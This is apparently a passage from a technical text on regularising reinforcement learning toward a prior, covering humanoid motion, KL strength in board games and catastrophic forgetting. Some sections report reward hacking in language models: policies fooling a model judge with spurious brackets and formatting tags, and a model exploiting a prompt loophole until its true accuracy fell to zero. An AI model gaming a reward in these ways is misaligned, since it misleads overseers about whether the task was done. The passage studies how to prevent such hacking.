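The **style critic** is a third value network, Q(s, a, z), that learns to predict the discounted sum of these rewards. FB-CPR reuses stored experience but rescores each step with the current discriminator. The discriminator's examples of the policy's behaviour come from the same store, which holds 5 million of the 30 million steps in a full run. The reward therefore compares the recordings with a mixture of recent policies, and only approximates the current policy's divergence from them.

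**The actor.** Finally, training adjusts the policy to increase

F(s, a, z)·z + α Q(s, a, z)

where α is the regularisation strength. In each round, 50 simulated humanoids collect 500 steps of experience between them, and the program then updates every network 50 times. A full run has 3 million updates.

### What BFM-Zero adds for a real robot

Li and colleagues kept this structure for BFM-Zero and added a second regularisation critic, which predicts the six physical penalties described earlier. The actor increases

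F·z + 0.05 Q_D + 0.02 Q_R

where Q_D is the style critic and Q_R the penalty critic. Because the discount weights add up to 50, a constant physical penalty of 1 per step lowers this sum by 1, and a constant style score of −1 lowers it by 2.5.

For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards equals the weighted sum of their values. In principle, one critic trained on the weighted sum of both regularisation rewards would therefore provide the same training signal as two separate critics. Separate critics let the designer see how much each term contributes and change its weight without training a critic on a new reward.

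Critics can also use information the robot lacks, because they are needed only in training. BFM-Zero's critics receive 463 numbers that describe the simulated body exactly. The policy receives only the robot's sensor readings, such as joint positions and the direction of gravity, and a short history of readings and commands. The policy has 31.9 million of the system's 440.5 million parameters.

BFM-Zero gives the style reward as D/(1 − D) in its main text but as log D − log(1 − D), the formula used in FB-CPR, in its algorithm listing. The table compares both with −log(1 − D), the bonus that Liu and Lau used for their walker.

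| D | log D − log(1 − D) | D/(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 9 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 4.61 |

The difference matters to anyone who rebuilds the system because, without the logarithm, the reward is never negative and a few states with D near 1 can dominate the critic. The reward also fails as a measure of distance. With an ideal discriminator, the average of p_M/p_π over the policy's visits is 1 for every policy that covers the recorded states, however different its behaviour. The main text probably omits the logarithm by mistake, since the paper says it follows FB-CPR here.

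### One actor update with invented numbers

The lunge from the start of this section shows how the three terms combine. All the values below are invented, except for BFM-Zero's weights.

| | Lunge | Ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| Task value, F·z | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| Style critic, Q_D | −24 | 0 |
| Penalty critic, Q_R | −25 | −5 |
| 0.05 × Q_D | −1.2 | 0 |
| 0.02 × Q_R | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Total | 18.3 | 18.4 |

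The lunge scores 1.5 higher than the ordinary step on task value alone, but 0.1 lower with both regularisers. Both are needed to reverse the ranking, since the lunge would still lead by 0.3 with only the style critic and by 1.1 with only the penalty critic.

A real policy does not choose from a list. It outputs continuous joint commands, and training follows the slope of the total. Let the action be a number between 0 (the step) and 1 (the lunge), and suppose each value changes in a straight line between them. The slope is +1.5 from the task, −1.2 from style and −0.4 from the penalties, which makes −0.1. If the policy's current action is 0.60, an update with a step size of 0.1 moves it to 0.59. The task term alone would have moved it to 0.75. (In practice, the update changes the network's weights, and the action changes as a result.)

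### Which parts of FB-CPR matter

Tirinzoni and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FB-CPR and trained each version five times. When the discriminator saw only the state and not z, the policy followed recorded motions less well but did about equally well on rewards. This fits the example of walking and crawling, because many natural movements can earn a reward for moving forwards, whereas following a motion requires a particular one.

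Removing the task term, F·z, from the actor's objective made performance worse on both rewards and following motions. The second result makes sense because the task term, like the style critic, favours imitation when z comes from a recorded clip. Averaging B over a clip gives the same z as a reward for states that are more common in the clip than in the training data.

Removing the regulariser reduced performance far more. The original forward-backward method, which has no discriminator or style critic, averaged 24 on the reward tasks, compared with 152 for FB-CPR. It also could not follow any of the recorded motions. A humanoid with 69 control inputs mostly falls over when it explores at random, so it seldom reaches the states it needs to learn from. The regulariser guides it to those states, and in this case improves capability as well as naturalness.

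When z came only from recorded clips during training, the policy did worse on rewards and no better at following motions. When every z was random, it did much worse on both.

The team also tested whether good data could replace regularised online training. They saved all 30 million steps that one FB-CPR agent had collected and trained a forward-backward policy on them, without new trials or a discriminator. This policy performed substantially worse than FB-CPR.

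Another version replaced the discriminator with behavioural cloning, using actions from a trained FB-CPR policy. The discriminator still gave better results on rewards and on following motions. One likely reason is that cloning corrects the policy only in recorded states, while the discriminator also scores states the policy reaches through its own mistakes.

Making z very short or very long can hurt performance. With 32 or 64 numbers, FB-CPR never learned some of the hardest movements, such as cartwheels. Its performance levelled off at 128 to 256 and fell at 512, a drop that Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute mainly to keeping the other settings fixed. In BFM-Zero, scores on tasks specified by a reward kept improving up to 512 and fell at 1,024. When Li and colleagues searched directly for a better z on some of the tasks where the largest model had struggled, that model matched or beat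 smaller ones. The policy could already perform those tasks, but the method for converting a reward to z had not produced the right behaviour.

### The penalty on each token in language models

Language models need no discriminator to compute the penalty, because the prior π₀ gives token probabilities directly. The penalty λ ln[π(token)/π₀(token)] is subtracted from the reward for each token. The prior stays fixed unless the designer replaces it, whereas a discriminator has to be updated as the policy changes, so the critic trained on its output has to predict a reward that keeps changing.

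Later penalties matter here too, since a common opening phrase may lead to a strange paragraph. Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty in the reward, so their value network predicted the final reward minus all later penalties, much as AMP's single value network combined task and style. The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 has no critic and puts the penalty directly into the training loss. Each token's penalty then affects only that token's probability, not the probabilities of the earlier tokens that led to it.

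A critic that predicts later penalties cannot fix a prior that allows the wrong behaviour. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, where the teacher stayed silent, an accurate critic would have predicted only a small penalty for silence.

### When the discriminator wins too easily

Early in training, almost any discriminator can distinguish a flailing humanoid from a person. If it gives all the policy's movements the same very low score, the policy gets no signal about which are less bad. In AMP, for instance, the style reward is zero whenever the discriminator outputs −1 or lower. The logarithm in FB-CPR's reward helps somewhat, because raising D from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.69 to that reward but would add only 0.001 to a reward of −log(1 − D).

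A discriminator can also learn to distinguish the policy's motion from human motion by detecting the recording flaws mentioned earlier, or human movements that the simulated body cannot make. It will then always recognise the policy, however natural its gait.

The main defence is a gradient penalty, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes with small changes in its input, so a small improvement in movement brings a small improvement in score. AMP applies the penalty to recorded samples, and Peng and colleagues found it the most important component of their system. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the finished movements had visible flaws.

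Tirinzoni and colleagues compared this penalty with one that pushes the slope towards 1 at points between recorded and generated samples. They tried weights of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 15. Training was unstable without a penalty. Both penalties worked best at a weight of 10, and the second gave better results. BFM-Zero also uses a gradient penalty with a weight of 10.

FB-CPR and BFM-Zero also slow the discriminator's learning, setting its learning rate to a tenth and a thirtieth of the policy's, respectively. AMP trains the discriminator on the policy's older movements as well as its latest ones, to keep the discriminator from overfitting to the most recent batch.

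A discriminator given too little information causes the opposite problem. When Peng and colleagues removed velocities from its input, a character meant to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. Even with velocities, a character meant to do a front flip sometimes shuffled forwards instead. AMP's style reward may have contributed, because it is never negative and a fall ended the episode on most tasks, so staying upright always preserved the chance of more reward. FB-CPR's episodes always last 300 steps, which removes that incentive.

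AMP could also end up imitating only a few of the recorded behaviours. Giving the discriminator z counters this, because it then judges the policy against each clip separately. Both later systems also train more on neglected clips. BFM-Zero starts episodes from clips it follows badly up to 64 times as often as from those it follows well.

### Critics on different scales and conflicting penalties

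The actor's objective adds values from separate networks, and the scale of those values changes during training. If task values grow from 20 to 200 while style values stay the same, a fixed weight reduces the style critic's relative influence tenfold. FB-CPR therefore multiplies α by the average absolute task value in each batch. With α = 0.01 and an average of 20, the style critic's weight is 0.2. BFM-Zero's listing shows no such rescaling, so its weight of 0.05 is not directly comparable with FB-CPR's 0.01.

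The rescaling is only a rough correction because it uses the overall size of the task values, while the choice between two actions depends on the difference between their values. Adding 20 to every action's task value would leave these differences unchanged but raise the style critic's weight. Because the rescaling uses a single average for the whole batch, the style critic also has relatively more influence on behaviours with small task values.

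A policy can exploit errors in a critic just as it can exploit errors in a reward, so FB-CPR trains two copies of the style critic and uses the lower of their predictions.

Even accurate critics can conflict. Peng and colleagues trained a character to move at target speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second, but gave the discriminator only recordings of walking. The character walked whatever the target speed and missed the faster targets. It earned 0.46 of the maximum task reward, compared with 0.90 when the recordings also included jogging and running.

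Two regularisers can cancel each other out. Suppose a fast dance turn is common in the recordings but strains the robot's joints. If it raises the style critic's value by 16 and lowers the penalty critic's by 40, BFM-Zero's weights scale these changes to +0.8 and −0.8. The regularisers then have no net effect on the turn, even if both weights are raised in proportion, so the task value alone determines whether the robot performs it.

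This would not show up in the policy's total loss, so each critic's weighted contribution is worth recording separately. If two large contributions keep cancelling each other out on the same movement, it is probably better to remove or adapt the recordings that the robot cannot safely copy.

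## Setting the strength of the penalty

The regularisation strength λ sets how much extra reward the policy must gain to justify moving further from the prior. At λ = 2, moving one nat further is worthwhile only if it adds at least two points of reward. That is strict if the whole task is worth five points but negligible if it is worth a thousand, so a value that works for one system can be useless for another. A designer can try several strengths, calculate one from the quality of the reward, or fix an acceptable distance and let training find λ. Some recent methods change λ or the prior during training, or constrain the training updates instead.

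### Trying several strengths

A designer who chooses λ by trial needs separate measures of performance and naturalness. Board games provide both, because records of human games include the moves as well as the results.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested a range of strengths in chess and Go. Their programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game one at a time. In each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

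Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (n(a) + 1)

where Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, τ(a) is its probability under the prior, N is the number of visits to the position so far, and n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move. The second term draws the search towards moves that people often play, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. Grill and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the resulting policy approximately maximises expected value minus a KL penalty. For a fixed amount of search, c plays the part of λ.

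The priors were networks trained to imitate people. For chess, the team used the Maia networks, which other researchers had trained on about 10 million online games for each band of player ratings. For Go, it trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows the percentage of moves on which each program's first choice matched the human move. The standard errors are at most about 0.1 percentage points.

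| Weight on the prior, c | Chess, rating 1100 | Chess, rating 1500 | Chess, rating 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 51.3 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.5 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

Accuracy peaked at a moderate setting in every column, and the best setting was lower for stronger players. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan further ahead and respond to smaller differences in value. A network that only imitates moves misses some of this planning, so a little search makes its play more human. At some settings, the search won more than 90% of games against the prior alone and still predicted human moves better than the prior did. Performance and naturalness conflicted only when the penalty was weak, as at c =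 0.5, where the search predicted human moves less well than the prior.

The team then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and compete for territory in Europe. They used the no-press version, where players cannot talk. The program considers up to 30 likely actions for each player and looks one turn ahead. It repeatedly adjusts each player's policy to raise that player's expected score minus λ times the policy's KL divergence from an imitation policy. A player as good as its opponents would average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%.

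At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much as that policy against six copies of it. At λ = 0.001, the program scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better.

If people choose one action a hundred times as often as another, the program becomes equally likely to choose either once the rarer action is worth λ ln 100 more. That difference is 46 percentage points of the final score at λ = 0.1 and about half a percentage point at λ = 0.001. The program with λ = 0.1 therefore departs from human habits mainly to avoid serious blunders.

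Jacob and colleagues could change λ when the program played, without retraining any network. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, make an agent's intentions easier to recognise by subtracting a penalty from the action values of a trained policy, so the penalty's strength can also be changed without retraining. When the penalty is part of training, testing each strength takes a full run, and usually several because results vary.

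### Predicting people and playing against them

In the Diplomacy program, λ described how closely other players would keep to ordinary human play and also set how closely the program itself would. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separated these two uses.

The agent Diplodocus plans as if each player's λ were equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, but chooses its own move at 0.0001. The other players don't know its λ, so it plans as if they expect the same mixture from it. On the first turn, it assumes higher values for everyone and plays at 0.01, which gives more varied and more humanlike openings.

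A high λ helps predict what people will do, but the best answer to a human move may not be the one a person would make. An agent can also underestimate people. BRBot, a comparison agent, learned to play with no penalty against opponents that followed the imitation policy almost exactly. It averaged 18% in a varied pool of programs, while two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people are less likely than the imitation policy to make very bad moves, so an agent that relies on such moves does worse.

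The team also ran a 200-game tournament in which each game had one program and six players from a pool of 62 people. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% on average, BRBot 23%, and an agent trained without human data 13%. The Diplodocus versions ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Each average has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the tournament does not establish that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best people. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

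### Calculating λ from the reward

A designer who cannot measure the true outcome cannot choose λ by trial, but can still calculate a limit on how far the best policy will move from the prior. Copying the prior incurs no penalty, so the best policy's penalty is never larger than D, the range of possible rewards. Its KL divergence from the prior is therefore at most D/λ. Jacob and colleagues prove a version of this for their algorithm. In Diplomacy, where D is 1, the limit is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001, which is too high to be useful.

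Laidlaw and colleagues give a more precise formula. Their lower bound on the true reward leads to an objective that subtracts λ√χ² from the proxy reward, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures and

λ = σ √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the prior, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. A correlation of 0.99 gives a λ of 0.14 standard deviations, 0.9 gives 0.44 and 0.5 gives 0.87. Because σ is part of the formula, doubling every reward doubles λ and leaves the best policy unchanged.

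The formula also limits the range of λ worth searching. The proxy gain cannot exceed σ√χ², so at λ = σ no departure from the prior is worthwhile. Laidlaw and colleagues tested values from σ down to 0.01σ, or 0.0001σ for the language model. Even 0.01σ would be right only if the correlation were 0.99995.

These numbers apply neither to a KL penalty nor to a penalty on χ² without the square root. Laidlaw and colleagues found less theoretical guidance for the KL penalty and searched a wider range of strengths. They also found that χ² and occupancy penalties worked well over a larger range of strengths than penalties on actions did, so an error in λ matters less with χ² and occupancy penalties.

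r is hard to estimate when nobody can write down the true reward. But r concerns only the prior's behaviour, so a designer can record some of it, ask people to rate how well it serves the real aim, and compare their ratings with the proxy. With 100 independent ratings and a measured correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93, so λ could be from 0.36 to 0.52 standard deviations.

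Random errors in the ratings make the measured correlation too low and λ too high, which is the safer mistake. A bias that the raters share with the proxy, such as overrating confident answers, makes the correlation too high and λ too low. In tasks with many steps, people also have to rate single moments, such as a few seconds of traffic, and may find it hard to judge what these will lead to. For a learned reward, comparing it with a much larger reward model is cheaper than collecting human ratings, though the two models may share faults.

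After training, the designer can use the same estimate of r to check whether the policy's lower bound is above zero.

### Fixing the distance and letting λ follow

Sometimes a designer knows how far behaviour may depart from the prior but not how much reward that departure is worth. Tan, Tian and Denoyer (2022), in *Regularized Soft Actor-Critic for Behavior Transfer Learning*, studied such a case at the games company Ubisoft. In their game, a car had to cross the map and hit another car. It also had to imitate a recording in which it drove backwards in circles in the lower half of the map, so a perfect imitation would never reach the target.

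The team first gave the car a reward of 1 for the hit and tried 11 fixed imitation rewards, from 0 to 1, with one training run each. They measured imitation by cross-entropy, the average of −ln π₀(a) over the car's actions, where π₀ is a policy trained on the recording. Lower values mean closer imitation.

| Imitation reward | Cross-entropy | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.92 |
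| 0.2 | 1.44 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | −0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.43 | −0.43 |

The car completed the task in the recorded style only with a reward of 0.1. At 0.2 and above, it imitated the recording but failed the task.

Tan and colleagues then set a limit on cross-entropy and adjusted λ (their β) automatically. They raised λ when the measured value was above the limit and lowered it when the value was below, in proportion to the difference, but never let λ fall below zero. With a limit of 1.5 and a step size of 0.1, a measured value of 1.7 would raise λ by 0.02, and a value of 1.4 would lower it by 0.01.

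They trained cars with limits of 1.5, 1.55 and 1.6, using five runs for each. All three limits fall between the first two rows of the table, in a range that none of the fixed rewards had reached. The cars met their limits and completed the task. With stricter limits, the total reward was lower and λ took longer to stabilise.

A limit on divergence also protects against changes in reward scale. If every reward doubled while λ stayed at 2, the three-action robot would exploit the simulator fault 50% of the time instead of 9%. If its divergence were instead limited to the original 0.16 nats, λ would rise to 4 and the robot would still exploit the fault 9% of the time.

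On the other hand, a policy under a limit will depart from the prior as far as the limit allows, even for a tiny gain in reward, whereas under a fixed λ the penalty would outweigh such a small gain. A limit on the average also allows large departures in a few places, as happened with the silent teacher under its KL budget. A limit on cross-entropy has a further weakness. Because cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the policy's entropy, a policy can meet the limit partly by becoming less varied, without matching the prior any better.

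### Moving the reference

Another option is to reset the reference to the current policy periodically, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. In theory, resetting only weakens the penalty. Each round of training multiplies an action's probability by exp(reward/λ), before normalisation, so five rounds at λ = 1 have the same optimum as one round at λ = 0.2. For the three-action robot, a second round at λ = 1 would raise the exploit's probability from 50% to 99%.

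Experiments do not always match this theory, because training rarely reaches the optimum. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the true reward. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference policy and 78.1% of the time with resets. Resets helped three of the four models tested and made almost no difference to the fourth (82.0% against 82.5%). Lowering λ with a fixed reference policy did not work as well as resets.

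The team explains the benefit of resets by changes in the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the network's weights. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. Each new round then started from a policy that the reward model could score more accurately. The benefit depended on training past the point where the reward stopped rising before each reset.

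If the reference model follows the policy too quickly, the penalty can stop keeping the policy close to the original model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, trained an image generator to render legible text. With a fast-moving reference, the reward rose sooner, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well for legibility but left out the rest of the prompt. They therefore updated the reference slowly and added a second penalty for diverging from the fixed original model.

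### Adjusting the penalty to each output

Zhu and colleagues also varied the strength of that second penalty from image to image by multiplying λ by the image's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. An image that scores 0.1 receives a tenth of the full penalty, so the model can move away from poor images quickly. The penalty is larger for high-scoring images because exploits of the reward are more likely among them. In their tests this sped up training with little visible loss of quality, though the evidence on quality was a comparison of sample images.

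The complete method raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, while a separate score for visual appeal fell slightly, from 5.39 to 5.33. On a task that required the right objects in the right places, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.93 and visual appeal rose to 5.44. But the method uses the proxy score to determine where the penalty is needed. It therefore applies the same strong penalty to an excellent image as to an exploit with the same score, and almost no penalty to a bizarre image with a score near zero.

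*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference model as an editor. The model receives the question and the policy's answer, with instructions to copy a correct answer exactly and otherwise make only the necessary corrections. The policy then trains on the edited answer as well as on the reward. If the answer needs no editing, the constraint nearly vanishes. The program discards any edit that does not raise the reward.

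The team compared the editor with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, on conversation and programming problems. Under the fixed penalty, the divergence and the reward both levelled off. With the editor, both kept rising. Without a constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed. The team had raised the learning rate until training with a default KL penalty began to collapse, so these were hard conditions for a fixed penalty.

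In a separate test on four programming benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved an average of 25.2% of problems before training, 29.3% after training with the established method DAPO, and 33.0% with the editor added. Adding the editor increased training time from 17.8 to 26.3 hours. The editor also supplies better answers to learn from, so the gain may not come from the constraint alone.

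This method requires a reward that is hard to exploit. Tests that run the code nearly meet this requirement. If the reward is faulty, an edit that replaces an exploit with an honest answer will usually lower the score, so the program will discard the edit.

### Constraining the updates instead

Ackermann and colleagues later dropped the prior altogether. They argue that a policy that exploits a reward often sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change in its weights would lose much of the reward. Their method, gradient regularisation, steers training towards broader peaks by subtracting a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the reward. It computes the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once at slightly shifted ones, so an update takes 150 milliseconds instead of 60. This is still far less than the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

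The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 models. The first column shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's reply to a reference reply. The other columns show accuracy on school mathematics after training with either an exact check of the answer or a score from a small language model that had seen the correct answer.

| Training | Replies preferred, 3B model | Maths, exact check, 1.5B model | Maths, model as judge, 1.5B model |
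|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The team searched for the best strength of each regulariser in the first column, so a poor choice of λ does not explain the KL penalty's worse results there. With an exact check, the KL penalty did not help, and it lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. With a model as judge, training without regularisation failed badly. In some of these runs, policies fooled the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags.

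Gradient regularisation protects against a faulty reward but has no model of ordinary behaviour, so it would not keep a robot's gait human. It can also fail to protect against a faulty reward, because a wrong answer might lie on a broad peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not encounter it.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, may have found such a case. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured the true reward on problems without the loophole. With ordinary training, the true reward reached 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. Gradient regularisation slowed the fall, to 0.39 after one pass, but the reward still ended at zero. Using a loophole in the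 prompt may be a behaviour that survives small changes to the weights.

Deng and colleagues looked at the direction of the updates instead of their size. They compared the main direction in which the weights had moved by step 20 with the main direction by step 80. In a run without the loophole, the average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run that exploited the loophole, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity was below 0.1.

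The remedy starts with a short period of supervised training on clean examples. It then identifies the one, five or ten main directions in which this training changes each layer's output. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. After two passes through the data, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53.

The method requires clean examples of the task, and the model may be unable to learn a skill that needs some other direction. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole. Every run also had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which was too weak to prevent the collapse, and they did not test a stronger one.

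### Signs of a wrong setting

When the penalty is too weak, the proxy reward rises while independent measures fall. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the earlier method DiffusionNFT reached a text accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for their own method. But its score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences, was −0.81, compared with 0.87 for both their method and the untrained generator.

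Average accuracy can hide a decline on the hardest questions. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics with an exact check and no regularisation. On the questions the model had found hardest, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest, accuracy kept rising, from 87.0% to 87.9%. Growth in the gradient may give an earlier warning, since it coincided with the start of reward hacking in the runs that used a model as judge. A small gradient is weaker evidence that training is going well, because the policy may have settled on a broad but wrong peak.

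If the penalty is too strong, the reward and the divergence level off together, and the policy keeps the prior's faults. In Diplomacy, the imitation policy kept its blunders and averaged 7.9% in a mixed pool of programs, compared with 32.9% for the version with search at λ = 0.001. When training adjusts λ to meet a limit, a λ that stays at zero means the limit has no effect, and a λ that keeps rising means the policy cannot meet it.

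A reward that has stopped rising can also mean that the policy has little left to learn. One way to check is to continue training briefly from the same point with a lower λ. If the independent measures rise along with the proxy, the penalty was too strong. If only the proxy rises, it is better to restore the old λ.

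## Keeping the abilities a model already had

A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks. Examples of a new task don't show how changing those weights affects the old tasks, so training on them can erase old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won 41.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 on a test of general conversation. It won none after supervised fine-tuning (training to copy example answers) on an arithmetic puzzle, but 42.0% when it was instead trained on the same puzzle with reinforcement learning.

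There is a simple reason to expect distance from the starting model to predict the loss. Suppose the old model had fully learned a task, so that its predictions p_old match how often each answer is correct. Its error on one question is −ln of the probability it gives the correct answer. If further training changes the predictions to p_new, the average error rises by

Σ p_old(y) [−ln p_new(y)] − Σ p_old(y) [−ln p_old(y)] = KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

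Forgetting on a fully learned task is therefore exactly a KL divergence, as *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out. The old model is the first argument of this divergence, whereas it is the second in the usual penalty. This order makes the divergence large when the new model has stopped giving answers that the old one often gave.

Using the identity requires data from the old task, and a language model has too many old tasks to list. It would be much more convenient if divergence on the new task also predicted the loss.

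### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that it did. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and taught a robot model to pick up a can in simulation. For each skill they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning on the language models, they used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, which generates several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

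The team trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. At the same accuracy on the new skill, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old skills than supervised fine-tuning did. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced other abilities. Larger models had the same problem, and supervised fine-tuning to high accuracy in chemistry substantially damaged other abilities at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

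To study the cause, the team built a small test called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so every even answer is correct for a 4. The team first trained the network on 500 of these images and 500 pictures of clothing, then trained it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

Many ways of labelling the digits are perfectly correct, but some are much further than others from what the network already does. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. The closest perfectly correct distribution gives each even digit 20% and each odd digit zero. Its KL divergence from the starting network is 0.11 nats. Labelling every even digit "0" is equally correct, but its divergence is 1.7 nats.

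Supervised training on arbitrary labels, such as 0 for even and 1 for odd, caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But supervised training on the least-KL labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network that had learned by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. Forgetting depended more on the network's final distribution than on the training algorithm.

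Across all these runs, a quadratic fit to KL(old ‖ new) on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). R² was 0.93 for KL(new ‖ old), 0.80 for total variation distance, and 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, R² for KL(old ‖ new) was 0.71.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, exp(reward/λ) multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. As the penalty weight λ approaches zero, wrong answers vanish and correct ones keep their original proportions. Of all the policies that give only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL(new ‖ old). Shenfeld and colleagues prove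 that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the same policy without a penalty. Neural networks do not fully meet those conditions, and the proof concerns KL(new ‖ old), although KL(old ‖ new) predicted forgetting best.

### A weaker correlation

Chen and colleagues also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve the arithmetic puzzle, and measured how far average scores fell on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. In one comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's general-knowledge score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the general-knowledge score by 14.6 points with no average loss on the other tasks.

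But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 (R² = 0.27 for a linear fit). The mixture of tasks explains more of the difference from *RL's Razor* than the order of the two models in the KL divergence does, because both teams measured KL(old ‖ new) on the new task. The table gives the KL divergence, then the loss on other tasks in percentage points. "Own answers" means supervised training on correct answers from the original model, and "expert answers" means supervised training on answers from a larger one.

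| Model and training | Instructions | General knowledge | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, own answers | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, expert answers | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, own answers | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, expert answers | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
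| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Supervised training on the puzzle produced divergences more than ten times as large as on the other tasks, but not correspondingly more forgetting. Pooling the three tasks therefore hides much of the relationship between divergence and forgetting. The correlation within each task is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two.

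Each column has only six points, though, and most of the pattern comes from the gap between GRPO and supervised training. In four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised training, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. Some of this may be noise, since the team estimated each divergence from 100 examples.

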